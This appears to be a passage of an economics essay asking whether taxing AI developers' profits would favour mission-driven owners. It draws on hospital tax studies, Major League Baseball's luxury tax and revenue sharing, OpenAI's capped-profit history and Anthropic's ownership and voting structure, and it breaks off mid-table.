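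They suggest that hospitals in Republican states responded more because they viewed a Republican tax law more favorably. In Democratic states none of the estimates is significant, and separate data from California also show no increase in investment. But these results are weak evidence that hospitals in Democratic states did not respond, because the Democratic group has only a third as many observations and its equipment estimate for 2019 is higher than the Republican group's.

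A tax cut lets a hospital keep more of each dollar of profit, so its owners can accept a lower return before tax. Liew and Murphy also find in the California data that for-profits' pre-tax profits fell relative to nonprofits' in 2019, but the size of the fall is hard to explain by tax alone. A hospital that earned 10 percent of its revenue before tax at the old rate would need 8.2 percent at the new one to keep the same amount after tax, a drop of 1.8 points. The estimated fall is between 8 and 11 percent of revenue.

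The study excludes hospitals that switched between for-profit and nonprofit status, so it provides no evidence on which owners enter or leave. Its results suggest that taxed owners adjust their spending when taxes change, although it cannot separate the effects of the lower rate from those of the faster deductions. Liew (2024) still listed the study as a working paper that autumn, under a new title about the quality of care.

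### Whether nonprofit owners respond less to money

Duggan (2000) studied a California program that gave hospitals a financial reason to treat poor patients. Larson and Carroll's summary is that nonprofits responded to the incentive as much as for-profits did. Both kept the extra revenue as assets, and nonprofits did no more than for-profits to improve care for the poor. Liew and Murphy add that the money went into financial assets, which seems to conflict with what they found for the 2017 tax cut. The results may differ because the California program gave hospitals cash, while the tax cut also raised the after-tax return on new equipment.

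Brookings finds that nonprofit hospitals provide modestly more charity care than for-profits. Charity care, which is free or discounted treatment for patients who qualify for help, makes up 1.2 percent of expenses at the typical general hospital, and the share is nearly identical for both types. But when Brookings matched similar hospitals in similar markets for 2012 to 2017, nonprofits provided about 36 percent more. Charity care is only a few percent of hospital expenses, so this difference changes the budget very little.

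Nonprofits do better on other measures. In *Statement of Jill R. Horwitz*, written for a congressional committee, Horwitz (2025) associates nonprofit ownership with more of the services patients need and with less expensive care. Nonprofits are more likely to offer every type of service partly because they are larger, but she finds that ownership affects which services hospitals offer even after accounting for size. Estimates of hospitals' total public benefit depend heavily on what is counted. HFMA, an association for healthcare finance professionals, reports that the American Hospital Association puts the figure at $149 billion for 2022, while the Lown Institute puts it at $22 billion a year.

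A nonprofit's behavior also varies with its competitors. The blog Healthcare Economist describes a study by Horwitz and Nichols, which found that between 1988 and 2005, nonprofit hospitals in markets where for-profits were common were more likely to offer profitable services such as MRI scans and less likely to offer unprofitable ones such as HIV/AIDS treatment. Those markets may have differed in other ways, but if competition was the cause, for-profit rivals made nonprofits more commercial. If the same is true in AI, a tax that drove out profit-seekers would leave the remaining developers freer to follow their missions, whatever those were.

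Nonprofit hospitals accept lower returns than for-profit ones. In the matched sample, their operating margins were about 5 percentage points lower and their returns on assets nearly 9 points lower, yet they invested 104 percent more in land and buildings. In that respect they resemble ideologically driven developers. But a nonprofit has no shareholders who can demand their money back, so it can stay open at a low return even if its managers only want to run a large hospital. In *Ownership Form and Trapped Capital in the Hospital Industry*, Hansmann, Kessler and McClellan considered the nonprofit form as a possible reason hospital capacity had fallen more slowly than demand.

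Nonprofit hospitals also held about six times as much cash as comparable for-profits. Brookings studied 89 hospitals that converted from nonprofit to for-profit between 2012 and 2017 and found that their cash fell by roughly $20 million in the first year, about 60 percent of what the typical one had held. This evidence is only suggestive, because hospitals choose when to convert and the data don't show where the money went. Still, the drop is what one would expect if the hospitals had been holding the cash because of their nonprofit status rather than a plan to spend it on the mission.

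### Exemption and motive

The hospital evidence is hard to apply to AI mainly because nonprofit hospitals both have a mission and are exempt from the tax. The exemption alone could produce the whole effect. Suppose two hospitals, one for-profit and one nonprofit, each earn a return of 12 percent before tax, and their controllers would close them if the return after tax fell below 8 percent. At a tax rate of 35 percent, the for-profit keeps 7.8 percent and closes. The nonprofit keeps all 12 percent and stays open, although its controllers care just as much about the return. At a tax rate of 21 percent, the for-profit keeps about 9.5 percent and also stays open.

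Some economists don't assume that nonprofits have different motives from for-profits. In the model in *The Convergence Between For-Profit and Nonprofit Hospitals in the United States*, hospitals have identical objectives and choose the form of ownership, with its tax rules, that suits them best. *Nonprofit Production and Competition* likewise treats the choice of nonprofit status separately from any preference for goals other than profit. By contrast, according to Sjoquist and Stoycheva, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) argue that entrepreneurs choose nonprofit status to commit themselves to weaker financial incentives and that the tax exemption is irrelevant to the choice.

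Mission-led AI companies, including public benefit corporations, pay tax like any other company. A higher rate would take the same share of their profits as it would of a profit-seeking rival's, so they would have no tax advantage to help them outlast that rival. The hospital studies therefore probably overstate how far a difference in motive alone would shift the mix of owners. But they could also understate the effect, because they compare places whose state and local taxes differ fairly little, and a tax that took half of a developer's profits would be far outside that range.

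Florida provides more useful evidence of what happens when mission-led organizations lose their tax exemption. In 2006, its legislature moved the rules for assisted living homes, which provide housing and personal care, to another chapter of state law. This inadvertently ended the property tax exemption for nonprofit homes, and the legislature didn't restore it until 2017. Larson and Carroll used financial data for 2002 to 2018 to test ten measures of how the nonprofit homes operated. They found essentially no effect, apart from marginal evidence that total expenses fell.

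Evidence from fitness centers suggests the opposite. In *Nonprofit Tax Exemptions, For-profit Competition and Spillovers to Community Services*, Seim and Harrison (2019) estimated a model of local markets. The model predicts that if nonprofit centers lost their tax exemptions, the number of nonprofits entering the market would fall by 26 percent, while for-profit entry would stay the same. Their results suggest that the two kinds of center serve different customers, which would explain why for-profits wouldn't fill the gap.

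The two findings are compatible, because an existing home may stay open despite a tax that would have discouraged its founders from opening it. If AI developers behave similarly, a profit tax could leave existing mission-led developers in place but deter new ones. However, neither study tests a profit tax on its own, and an assisted living home can cover its costs without outspending its rivals.

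## Baseball's payroll tax and the owners who pay it

Baseball clubs compete for the same players and the same title, so one club's spending makes winning harder for the others, much as in a race between AI developers. Major League Baseball (MLB), the top professional league in the United States and Canada, imposes two levies on its clubs. The number of clubs is fixed at 30, so baseball can't show whether a tax drives competitors out. But owners seem to differ in how much they value winning for its own sake, so their reactions are relevant to the fourth step of the claim, that those who stay respond less to money.

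### A levy on payroll and a levy on revenue

Both levies come from the 2022–2026 agreement between the clubs and the players' union, the MLBPA. The competitive balance tax, usually called the luxury tax, applies to the part of a club's payroll above a threshold, which was $244 million in 2026. The rate depends on how far the payroll exceeds the threshold and how many years in a row it has done so.

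| Part of the 2026 payroll | First year over | Second year | Third year or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| $244–264 million | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| $264–284 million | 32% | 42% | 62% |
| $284–304 million | 62.5% | 75% | 95% |
| Above $304 million | 80% | 90% | 110% |

One year below the threshold returns a club to the first column. A club at least $40 million over the threshold also has a pick, usually its first, moved back ten places in the next amateur draft. The club loses talent rather than money, so this penalty may matter more to an owner who mainly wants to win.

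Suppose a club in the last column already has a payroll above $304 million and signs a player for $10 million a year. It also pays the league $11 million, so the player costs it $21 million. The same player would cost $12 million at a club that has just crossed the threshold for the first time, and $10 million at a club well below it.

Under revenue sharing, by contrast, each club essentially puts 48 percent of its local revenue, after deducting stadium costs but not payroll, into a pool that the league divides equally. A club that permanently earned an extra $10 million a year would pay in $4.8 million and get back a thirtieth of that, so it would keep about $5.4 million. The actual formula averages revenue over three years, and clubs in the largest markets can't receive money from the pool.

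The luxury tax therefore resembles the effort tax in the worked example, and revenue sharing resembles the prize tax, but neither match is exact. An effort tax on every competitor leaves their chances of winning unchanged, while the luxury tax burdens only the biggest spenders and so helps the rest. The luxury tax also covers only player costs, so a club can spend freely on scouts, coaches and data analysts. Revenue sharing leaves out playoff income, and the money goes to rival clubs instead of a government.

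The two levies also compound. The $21 million player would have to bring in about $39 million a year of the local revenue that clubs share to pay for himself, compared with about $19 million at a club below the threshold.

### Who pays

*World Series champion Dodgers top MLB luxury tax at $103 million* (Blum, 2024) and *Los Angeles Dodgers to pay record $169 million luxury tax* (Blum, 2025) list the official bills for the 2024 and 2025 seasons. Both lists came out in the third week of December. The 2026 column is an estimate that applies the agreement's rates to the payroll figures in Sports Illustrated's *How MLB's Salary Cap Proposal Would Reshape All 30 Teams*.

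| Club | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Dodgers | 103.0 | 169.4 | 183 |
| New York Mets | 97.1 | 91.6 | 102 |
| New York Yankees | 62.5 | 61.8 | 83 |
| Philadelphia Phillies | 14.4 | 56.1 | 61 |
| Toronto Blue Jays | 0 | 13.6 | 40 |
| Atlanta Braves | 14.0 | 0 | 3 |
| Texas Rangers | 10.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Houston Astros | 6.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| San Diego Padres | 0 | 7.0 | 6 |
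| San Francisco Giants | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Boston Red Sox | 0 | 1.5 | 9 |
| Chicago Cubs | 0.6 | 0 | 6 |
| All clubs | 311.3 | 402.6 | 494 |

*Luxury tax in millions of dollars. The 2026 estimates may not add up because of rounding.*

Several clubs watch the threshold. Toronto began 2024 with a projected payroll of $244.3 million, above that year's threshold of $237 million, and traded players during the summer until it was at $233.9 million. According to Dodger Blue's *Dodgers Part Of Record Total MLB Luxury Tax Payments For 2025 Season* (2025), Atlanta, San Francisco and the Cubs all paid the tax for 2024 and then got below the threshold in 2025. If Atlanta went over again in 2026, it would therefore pay 20 percent instead of 50 on the first dollars above the threshold. The Cubs opened the 2026 season $25,000 under, as Newsday (2026) reports, and Detroit was $2.5 million under. Detroit finished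 the season about $10 million under, on Sports Illustrated's figures, but the Cubs finished well over.

The Dodgers, Mets, Yankees and Phillies have paid the tax every year since 2022. The number of clubs in the top band rose from three in 2024 to four in 2025, and is estimated to reach five in 2026.

The league and the union added that band in 2022 to slow down one owner, Steve Cohen of the Mets, and people in baseball call it the "Cohen tax". His top rate rose from 90 percent in 2023 to 110 percent in 2024, and the Mets' payroll fell from $374.7 million to $347.7 million. The rate increase reduced the amount of each extra dollar he spent that reached a player from about 53 cents to about 48 cents. If the higher rate explained the whole payroll cut, the Mets' responsiveness would be about 0.8, not far below the 1 of a profit-seeker in the worked example.

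That probably overstates the tax's effect. Missing the playoffs in 2023 with a record payroll gave the Mets reason enough to cut it. Their payroll then rose again to an estimated $360 million or so in 2026, at the same tax rates. The Dodgers' payroll rose from $353 million in 2024 to an estimated $433 million in 2026, also with no change in their rates. Other influences on payroll are evidently large enough to hide the effect of a change in the tax.

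Newsday reports that the five highest-spending clubs outspent the five lowest by 4.7 to 1 in 2025, up from 3.6 to 1 in 2021, with luxury tax included. On payroll alone, the 2025 ratio is about 3.7 to 1, so most of the increase comes from the tax bills. The tax may have kept the richest clubs from pulling further ahead on payroll, but the gap might have stayed the same without it.

### Owners who want to win

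Harold Demsetz and Kenneth Lehn argued in *The Structure of Corporate Ownership* (1985) that some owners might accept lower profits because they enjoy deciding what their company produces. They said such companies have "amenity potential". Their examples of what owners enjoy included winning baseball's World Series and influencing public opinion through the media. The worked example calls this enjoyment non-monetary value.

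An owner with 2 percent of the shares who indulges such a taste passes 98 percent of the cost on to other shareholders. A sole owner bears all of it, so no other investor has a reason to object. Demsetz and Lehn therefore expected companies of this kind to have a few large owners. In their sample of 511 large American corporations, ownership was significantly more concentrated in mass media firms than in others. Their evidence on sports was less formal. They noted that most clubs belong to one person or a small group. This pattern fits the theory, but it doesn't show how much money any owner would give up to win. It does suggest that selection could happen without any club closing, because a buyer who values winning can outbid one who wants only the profit when a club is for sale.

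Peter Sloane proposed in 1971, writing about English soccer, that clubs pursue success on the field and treat money mainly as a limit on what they can do. Later economists simplified this to a club that spends everything it earns on winning. Rodney Fort and James Quirk analyzed revenue sharing among profit-maximizing clubs in 1995, and Stefan Késenne worked out the results for clubs that maximize wins.

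To see the difference, suppose a league has two clubs and a fixed supply of talent, and each club's share of the talent equals its share of the wins, w. The big-city club earns 160w − 50w², and the small-city club earns 120w − 50w².

| What owners maximize | Revenue pooled | Big-city club's share of wins | Total payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | None | 70% | 90 |
| Profit | Half | 70% | 45 |
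| Wins | None | 90% | 115 |
| Wins | Half | 57% | 117 |

A profit-maximizing club hires players until another win would earn no more than it costs. If two such clubs pool half their revenue, taking a win from the other is worth half as much to each, so both bid half as much and end up with the same players. But clubs that maximize wins spend whatever they have. Pooling moves money from the big-city club to the small-city one, which spends it on players, so wins are more evenly divided and total spending hardly changes.

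The fixed supply of talent matters here. Szymanski and Késenne showed in 2004 that in a Tullock-style contest, revenue sharing can make a league of profit-maximizing clubs less balanced.

Keeping the money in the league also matters. If a government took half of the revenue and kept it, the clubs that maximize wins could spend only 57.5, so the tax would constrain them even though a lower return wouldn't deter them. An owner with a large fortune outside the club could spend more than that, and some owners of AI developers have such fortunes.

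### Whether the heavy payers simply earn more

A club might also pay the luxury tax year after year because winning brings it more money than it would bring other clubs. Tax bills can't show whether this is the reason, because an effort tax works on either motive, and a profit-seeker in a rich market could react to it in the same way as an owner who loves winning. Owners' responses to a change in the revenue-sharing rate could distinguish the two, because revenue sharing takes only money. But the basic rate was 48 percent for every club throughout the agreement, so there is no such change to study. Most clubs are also private companies that don't publish accounts.

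Money explains the Dodgers' behavior fairly well. They won the World Series in 2024 and 2025, and EssentiallySports' *Mets’ Spending Spree Fuels Questions Over Dodgers’ “Ruining Baseball” Criticism* (2026) notes that critics point to their lucrative local television deal. In late 2026 they made no offer for the pitcher Tarik Skubal, who had finished the season with them. Sports Illustrated's *Dodgers’ Hesitance to Pursue Tarik Skubal Signals Seismic MLB Change Is Coming* attributes this partly to worry about a possible payroll limit.

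The Mets signed Skubal for $450 million over nine years. They had spent $1.44 billion on payroll and luxury tax in Cohen's first five seasons without winning a title, and they finished last in their division in 2026. They still committed $741 million to players before the agreement expired, more than the 20 lowest-spending clubs combined, according to Sports Illustrated's *Inside MLB's $3 Billion Spending Spree Before Baseball Officially Shut Down*.

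Skubal's contract counts as about $48.5 million a year for tax purposes. Under the 2026 rules, he would cost a club in the top band about $102 million a year. Because of revenue sharing, he would have to bring in about $190 million of local revenue to cover that. The Milwaukee Brewers won the World Series with a total 2026 payroll of about $155 million. Extra ticket sales and local broadcasting income are unlikely to explain the signing.

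Playoff income, which clubs don't share, and a rise in the club's value could each make up some of the difference. Cohen may also have expected the tax to fall. Even so, the Mets look more like the ideologically driven developer in the worked example than any other club does. The other regular payers are harder to classify. Philadelphia and the Yankees have paid heavily, but without knowing what they earn, it is impossible to say whether they are giving up profit.

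High spending doesn't guarantee success, which makes it harder to judge what owners expect to gain. In 2025, four of the five highest spenders reached the playoffs, but the 2026 World Series was the first since 1991 between two clubs with payrolls in the bottom half of the league. Gonzalez and Schoenfield (2026) point out in *How Los Angeles Dodgers, Tampa Bay Rays spend to win* that Tampa Bay, which lost the series, was spending roughly $90 million on its whole roster that year, less than the Dodgers' luxury tax bill for 2025.

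### The lockout and the proposed salary cap

The agreement expired on December 1, 2026, and the owners locked the players out the next day. It included no luxury tax after the 2026 season, so any tax for 2027 depends on a new agreement. The owners want to replace the tax with a salary cap, a fixed limit on payroll. Their latest proposal, according to CBS Sports' *MLB's biggest issues to be solved in the new CBA*, is a cap of $258.2 million and a minimum of $180.2 million from 2028. The union refuses any cap. It has proposed penalties for clubs that spend too little, which would make it more expensive for an owner to keep revenue-sharing money as profit.

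A cap would restrain a very determined owner more reliably than a tax, because the owner could not pay to exceed it. The Mets would have to cut $147 million, or 36 percent of their commitments, according to Diario Libre's *El brusco ajuste que exige la MLB para un nuevo pacto laboral* (2026). Total spending could still rise, since Sports Illustrated cites a league estimate, based on 2026 payrolls, that eight clubs would have to cut a total of $528 million and twelve would have to add a total of $636 million.

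The league justifies the cap as a way to give clubs in smaller cities a better chance. Scott Boras, the agent who announced Skubal's contract, blames private equity funds, which he says care about profit rather than championships. CityNews' *MLB says it is locking out players, advancing labor fight* (2026) reports his argument that the funds want fixed costs and more valuable clubs. Boras has an obvious interest in higher salaries, but the funds do have the incentives he describes. They have been able to buy minority stakes since 2019, and in 2025 the owners raised the limit from 15 to 20 percent of a club. Diario Libre cites Whitecap Sports Group's estimate that a cap would add up to $800 million to the value of each club.

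Every owner would share in that gain, so a majority might want a cap even without the funds. If the funds did help bring about a cap, they would have restrained the biggest spenders while staying invested, whereas outside investors in the worked example impose a limit by withdrawing their money.

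## OpenAI's cap on investor returns, 2019 to 2025

OpenAI has always depended on other people's money. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk founded it as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015, and Musk donated $38 million. By 2019, it expected to need billions of dollars, so it set up a company that could take investments but capped how much investors could earn. For investors, the cap worked like a 100 percent tax on returns above a very high threshold, except that a mission-led developer had imposed it on itself. The cap's history is relevant to the first and third steps of the claim because it shows how investors reacted to a lower return and whether OpenAI could still pay for frontier training.

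### The terms of the cap

OpenAI (2019) announced the new company as "capped-profit". Investors in the first round could earn up to 100 times their stake, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Later investors would each negotiate a cap in advance, and OpenAI expected these caps to be lower as it made progress. TechCrunch noted at the time that a $10 million investment would reach the cap only after generating $1 billion. Some observers doubted that OpenAI would differ from other start-ups in the end.

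Investors also had to accept that OpenAI's mission came first, even if they lost their whole investment. Only board members without a financial stake could vote on payouts. OpenAI said it was willing to avoid a race by merging with an organization that shared its values, even if its investors then got nothing. But it warned that it might change the arrangements "as the world changes".

An exhibit from Musk's later lawsuit lists some of the first investors. According to The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI before ChatGPT*, Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation each invested $50 million, the University of Michigan $20 million, a Y Combinator fund $10 million, and Paul Buchheit's trust $3 million. Michigan's "target redemption amount", the most it could receive under the cap, was $2 billion, or 100 times its investment.

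Some of these investors had motives besides money. OpenAI described its investors as "mission-aligned", and Fortune (2026) reports that Vinod Khosla also wanted to keep Chinese AI from dominating the West.

Microsoft is a clearer case of a profit-seeker. It invested $1 billion in 2019, but Fortune (2019) notes that it was not part of the first round and that later investors would have different caps. In 2021, Altman said the cap was down to "single digits", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. By early 2023, Microsoft had invested about $13 billion, and a memo to its board set its target at $92 billion, about seven times as much. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft would receive nearly half of OpenAI's financial returns until it reached its cap.

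The target was also due to rise with inflation and by another 20 percent a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it, according to Luciano-Adams (2026) in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. Leaving inflation aside, $92 billion would become $191 billion after four annual increases and about $570 billion after ten. An investor who could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere would therefore find the limit less restrictive the longer the profits took to arrive.

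### The cost of a cap that rarely applies

Suppose an investment has a 1 percent chance of returning 500 times the stake and otherwise returns nothing. Its expected value is 5 times the stake, but capping returns at 100 times the stake reduces that to 1 times the stake. The cap applies in only one case out of a hundred, yet it removes as much expected value as an 80 percent tax on the payout would.

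That can change the decision. If the payout takes ten years and other investments of equal risk earn 10 percent a year, the investor needs an average payout of about 2.6 times the stake to match them. The uncapped investment pays well above that on average, and the capped one pays well below it.

How much a cap costs depends on how the same average return is spread between likely and unlikely outcomes.

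| Chance of success | Payout if successful | Average, no cap | Average, cap of 100 | Average, cap of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 5 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 5% | 100 | 5 | 5 | 0.35 |
| 25% | 20 | 5 | 5 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |

*Payouts and averages are multiples of the stake. An unsuccessful investment returns nothing.*

A cap of 100 times the investment therefore affects only investors who hope to earn more than that. A cap of 7 times would make investments with a small chance of success worthless, but an investor with an even chance would still keep most of the value. OpenAI's plan to lower the cap as it made progress fits this pattern.

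Microsoft accepted a cap of about 7 times its investment when success was far from certain. If the full $92 billion had arrived after seven years, and the alternative was again 10 percent a year, Microsoft would have needed about a 28 percent chance of receiving it to break even. But Microsoft also gained benefits outside the cap, including exclusive rights to sell products based on OpenAI's technology. GeekWire describes an April 2022 email in which Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, worried that his company would become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. An investor with strategic reasons like these can accept a limited return on its stake and make money elsewhere. A general profit tax would be harder to get around, because it would also apply to Microsoft's profits from those products.

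### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) suggested a much milder limit for their proposed pledge to donate extreme profits. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year), 1 percent on the part between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent on the part between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that.

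In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion, and owes $488 billion. They assume that it then owes the same amount every year forever. Discounted to 2019, they put the cost of these payments at $65 billion. If the company has only a 1 percent chance of such profits, the expected cost is $649 million, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. (They give their discount rate as 10 percent, at which the expected cost would be closer to $1 billion, but this hardly affects the argument.)

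The cost is low mainly because the profits are unlikely and distant, which also makes them worth little to an investor today. A better measure is the share of profits the clause takes, which in this example is just under 10 percent whatever the odds of success. By that measure, the clause is far milder than OpenAI's cap in the 500-fold example. But if the chance of success rose to 50 percent, the expected cost would rise from $649 million to about $32 billion. A developer that close to success might also need far more capital, so a promise that cost little at first could become a serious disadvantage just when the developer was trying to raise the most money.

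O'Keefe and colleagues wanted companies that signed a windfall clause to stay competitive with those that didn't, and to have a reason to earn more at every level of profit. OpenAI's cap had neither safeguard, since its rivals had no cap and an investor who had reached the limit gained nothing from further profits.

They also accept that taxing the windfall might be better overall. A pledge is more practical because it needs the consent of individual companies rather than a political majority, and it can share the money across borders. But a limit set by private agreement is also easier to change, as OpenAI's later history shows.

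### How the cap ended

By late 2024, OpenAI's unusual structure was making it harder to raise money, according to Fortune (2024). That December, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its latest investors had reportedly already made their money conditional on a change. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* says that investors in the last two funding rounds before May 2025 could demand back $26.6 billion, plus interest, if OpenAI didn't end the nonprofit's control by certain deadlines.

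In May 2025, OpenAI decided that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It still intended to replace investors' profit-sharing units with ordinary stock, as Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati explained in *What OpenAI’s Governance Reversal Means*. Altman gave competition as a reason for dropping the cap, writing that the capped structure had made sense when it looked as if one effort might dominate the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses human abilities.

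The conversion went through in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Delaware's attorney general had issued a statement of no objection and that California's would not oppose the plan in court. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the new company and kept control of it. OpenAI put Microsoft's stake at roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion, and said it would have been 32.5 percent without the recent funding rounds. GeekWire reported that the new deal removed the caps on Microsoft's returns. According to Tom's Hardware, the agreement with Microsoft also completed the last steps to release a total of $30 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank.

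Whether the nonprofit gained depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said that OpenAI would have needed $275 billion to pay every investor's target under the 2023 terms. The nonprofit had its own target of $6.08 billion and would receive everything left after OpenAI had paid all the targets. If the targets had stayed fixed and no later investors had joined, a 26 percent share would be worth more to the nonprofit than the old terms if total payouts were below about $363 billion, and less if they were above it.

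If every target rose by 20 percent a year for four years, the old terms would give the nonprofit more than the new ones once the total payout passed about $750 billion. At a total payout of $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $442 billion under the old terms, compared with $260 billion for a 26 percent share. The new terms are therefore better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well, but better for investors if it earns the extreme profits that the cap was meant to redirect.

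Musk sued to undo the conversion. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that he asked the court to award the nonprofit up to $134 billion and remove Altman and Brockman. In May 2026, a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge upheld the verdict. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) explains that the jury never considered whether OpenAI's business had unlawfully enriched itself at the nonprofit's expense. Musk said he would appeal.

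### What the cap did to funding

The cap didn't keep profit-seeking investors out when it was far from being reached. Khosla paid $50 million for 5 percent of OpenAI, valuing the company at $1 billion. Without dilution in later rounds, that stake would have reached the cap only when the company was worth $100 billion. A university endowment and a start-up fund invested on similar terms, and Microsoft accepted a much lower cap.

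However, the cap may have discouraged other investors. Nadella testified that Microsoft took the risk when nobody else was willing to fund OpenAI. He had a reason to stress the risk, since Musk's lawyers were questioning the size of the return. Even if he was right, the lack of a product, rather than the cap, may have kept investors away.

By October 2025, returns large enough to reach the cap were no longer a remote prospect. Microsoft's stake implied that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion, and the company needed far more money than before. In March 2026, it raised $122 billion in a single round, more than nine times what Microsoft had invested by early 2023. OpenAI's lawyers argued at Musk's trial that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. OpenAI could not both keep the cap and raise as much money as it wanted, so it gave up the cap and kept competing at the frontier.

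In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Harvard law professor Jesse Fried similarly says that OpenAI chose its original nonprofit structure, but that its need for funds shaped what followed. He also thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement if its structure makes it hard to list its shares at a reasonable price.

Investors had reportedly made their funding conditional on ending the nonprofit's control, yet the conversion went ahead with that control in place and the cap gone. This suggests that they cared more about returns than about who controlled the company. They may also have stopped seeing the nonprofit as much of a threat. When its board fired Altman in November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and the board had to take him back.

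The larger funding rounds don't prove that the cap had limited OpenAI's fundraising, because ChatGPT's success would have attracted investors anyway. Investors had also supplied large sums in 2024 and 2025 before the cap ended, although many expected it to be removed. It is unclear how much OpenAI could have raised if investors had known the cap was permanent.

A tax could have a weaker or stronger effect than the cap. It would probably hurt OpenAI's position in the race less than a cap that reduced investors' expected return by the same amount, because the tax would also apply to OpenAI's domestic rivals.

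Profits above the cap went to the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, so the nonprofit gave up nothing by keeping the cap except the investment it might discourage. A tax would instead send the money to the treasury, leaving both the investors and the nonprofit with less.

The biggest difference between the cap and a tax is that OpenAI could change the cap by agreement with its investors, as long as the attorneys general didn't object. It couldn't renegotiate a tax, though it could lobby against one. OpenAI also couldn't easily do without outside capital. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* cites reports of an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $10 billion. If a tax had lowered investors' returns as much as the cap did, OpenAI would have had to spend less on the AI race or find funders willing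 to accept those returns.

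## Anthropic: founder control and dependence on investors

Investors cannot outvote the founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but the founders could not pay the company's bills themselves. The seven founders left OpenAI before starting Anthropic in 2021. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. The company's accounts help test the third step of the claim, that a developer that stays for reasons other than money can still pay for frontier training.

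The share sale has since gone ahead, and investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion in total (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Trading began on November 19. Six technology companies, including Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft, put in another $26 billion privately (The Tech Portal, 2026, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*). At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it may still have to issue.

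### Votes and ownership

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's business has been since 2025. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This requirement gives directors legal protection if they accept lower profits for the sake of the mission, but it doesn't require them to put the mission first.

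The voting rules matter more, because they separate control from ownership.

| Class of share | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
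| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Four of the seven can therefore decide, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can't do so alone. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the founders' voting rights don't depend on how much of the company they own and aren't diluted by new shares, so Anthropic could double the number of its ordinary shares without weakening the founders' control.

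The founders don't choose most of the directors, however. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the seven. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it can replace directors who refuse to do so. The trust can also lose its majority if one of its seats is vacant. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a blogger called loops noted that one of the four was vacant in early October, and that the chief executive could break ties. The trust's three directors could not then have outvoted the other three.

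Other groups may be able to override the trust. Before the share sale, Fortune described a "kill switch" that a supermajority of investors could use against Anthropic's structure. The company's charter contained no such mechanism, so loops inferred that it was in the trust's agreement, which is not public. After reviewing the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust.

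Founder control ends once most of the founders have left and the Class F share is gone. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then split into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms. This makes a hostile takeover harder, because a buyer cannot replace all the directors at once. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. Public investors would gain some influence over the minority of directors whom the trust doesn't choose, but would not control the board.

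If the founders and the trust agree, Anthropic can turn down a takeover, delay a profitable model or give up a market even if its investors object. It has also told investors not to expect a dividend in the foreseeable future. Those who object can sell their shares to other buyers but not back to the company, so Anthropic keeps the money they invested. But the founders cannot make anyone buy new shares or make suppliers wait for payment.

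### A large loss and plenty of cash

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, but it reported a net loss of $80.7 billion. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* attributes $72.4 billion of the loss to revaluing convertible notes and similar financing.

A convertible note is a loan that turns into shares. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion and promises the lender 10 million shares, worth $100 each. If the share price rises to $300, the company owes shares worth $3 billion and records a $2 billion loss, even though it has paid out no cash. Anthropic's reported losses were so large because investors had come to value it more highly.

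| | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 | 17.0 |
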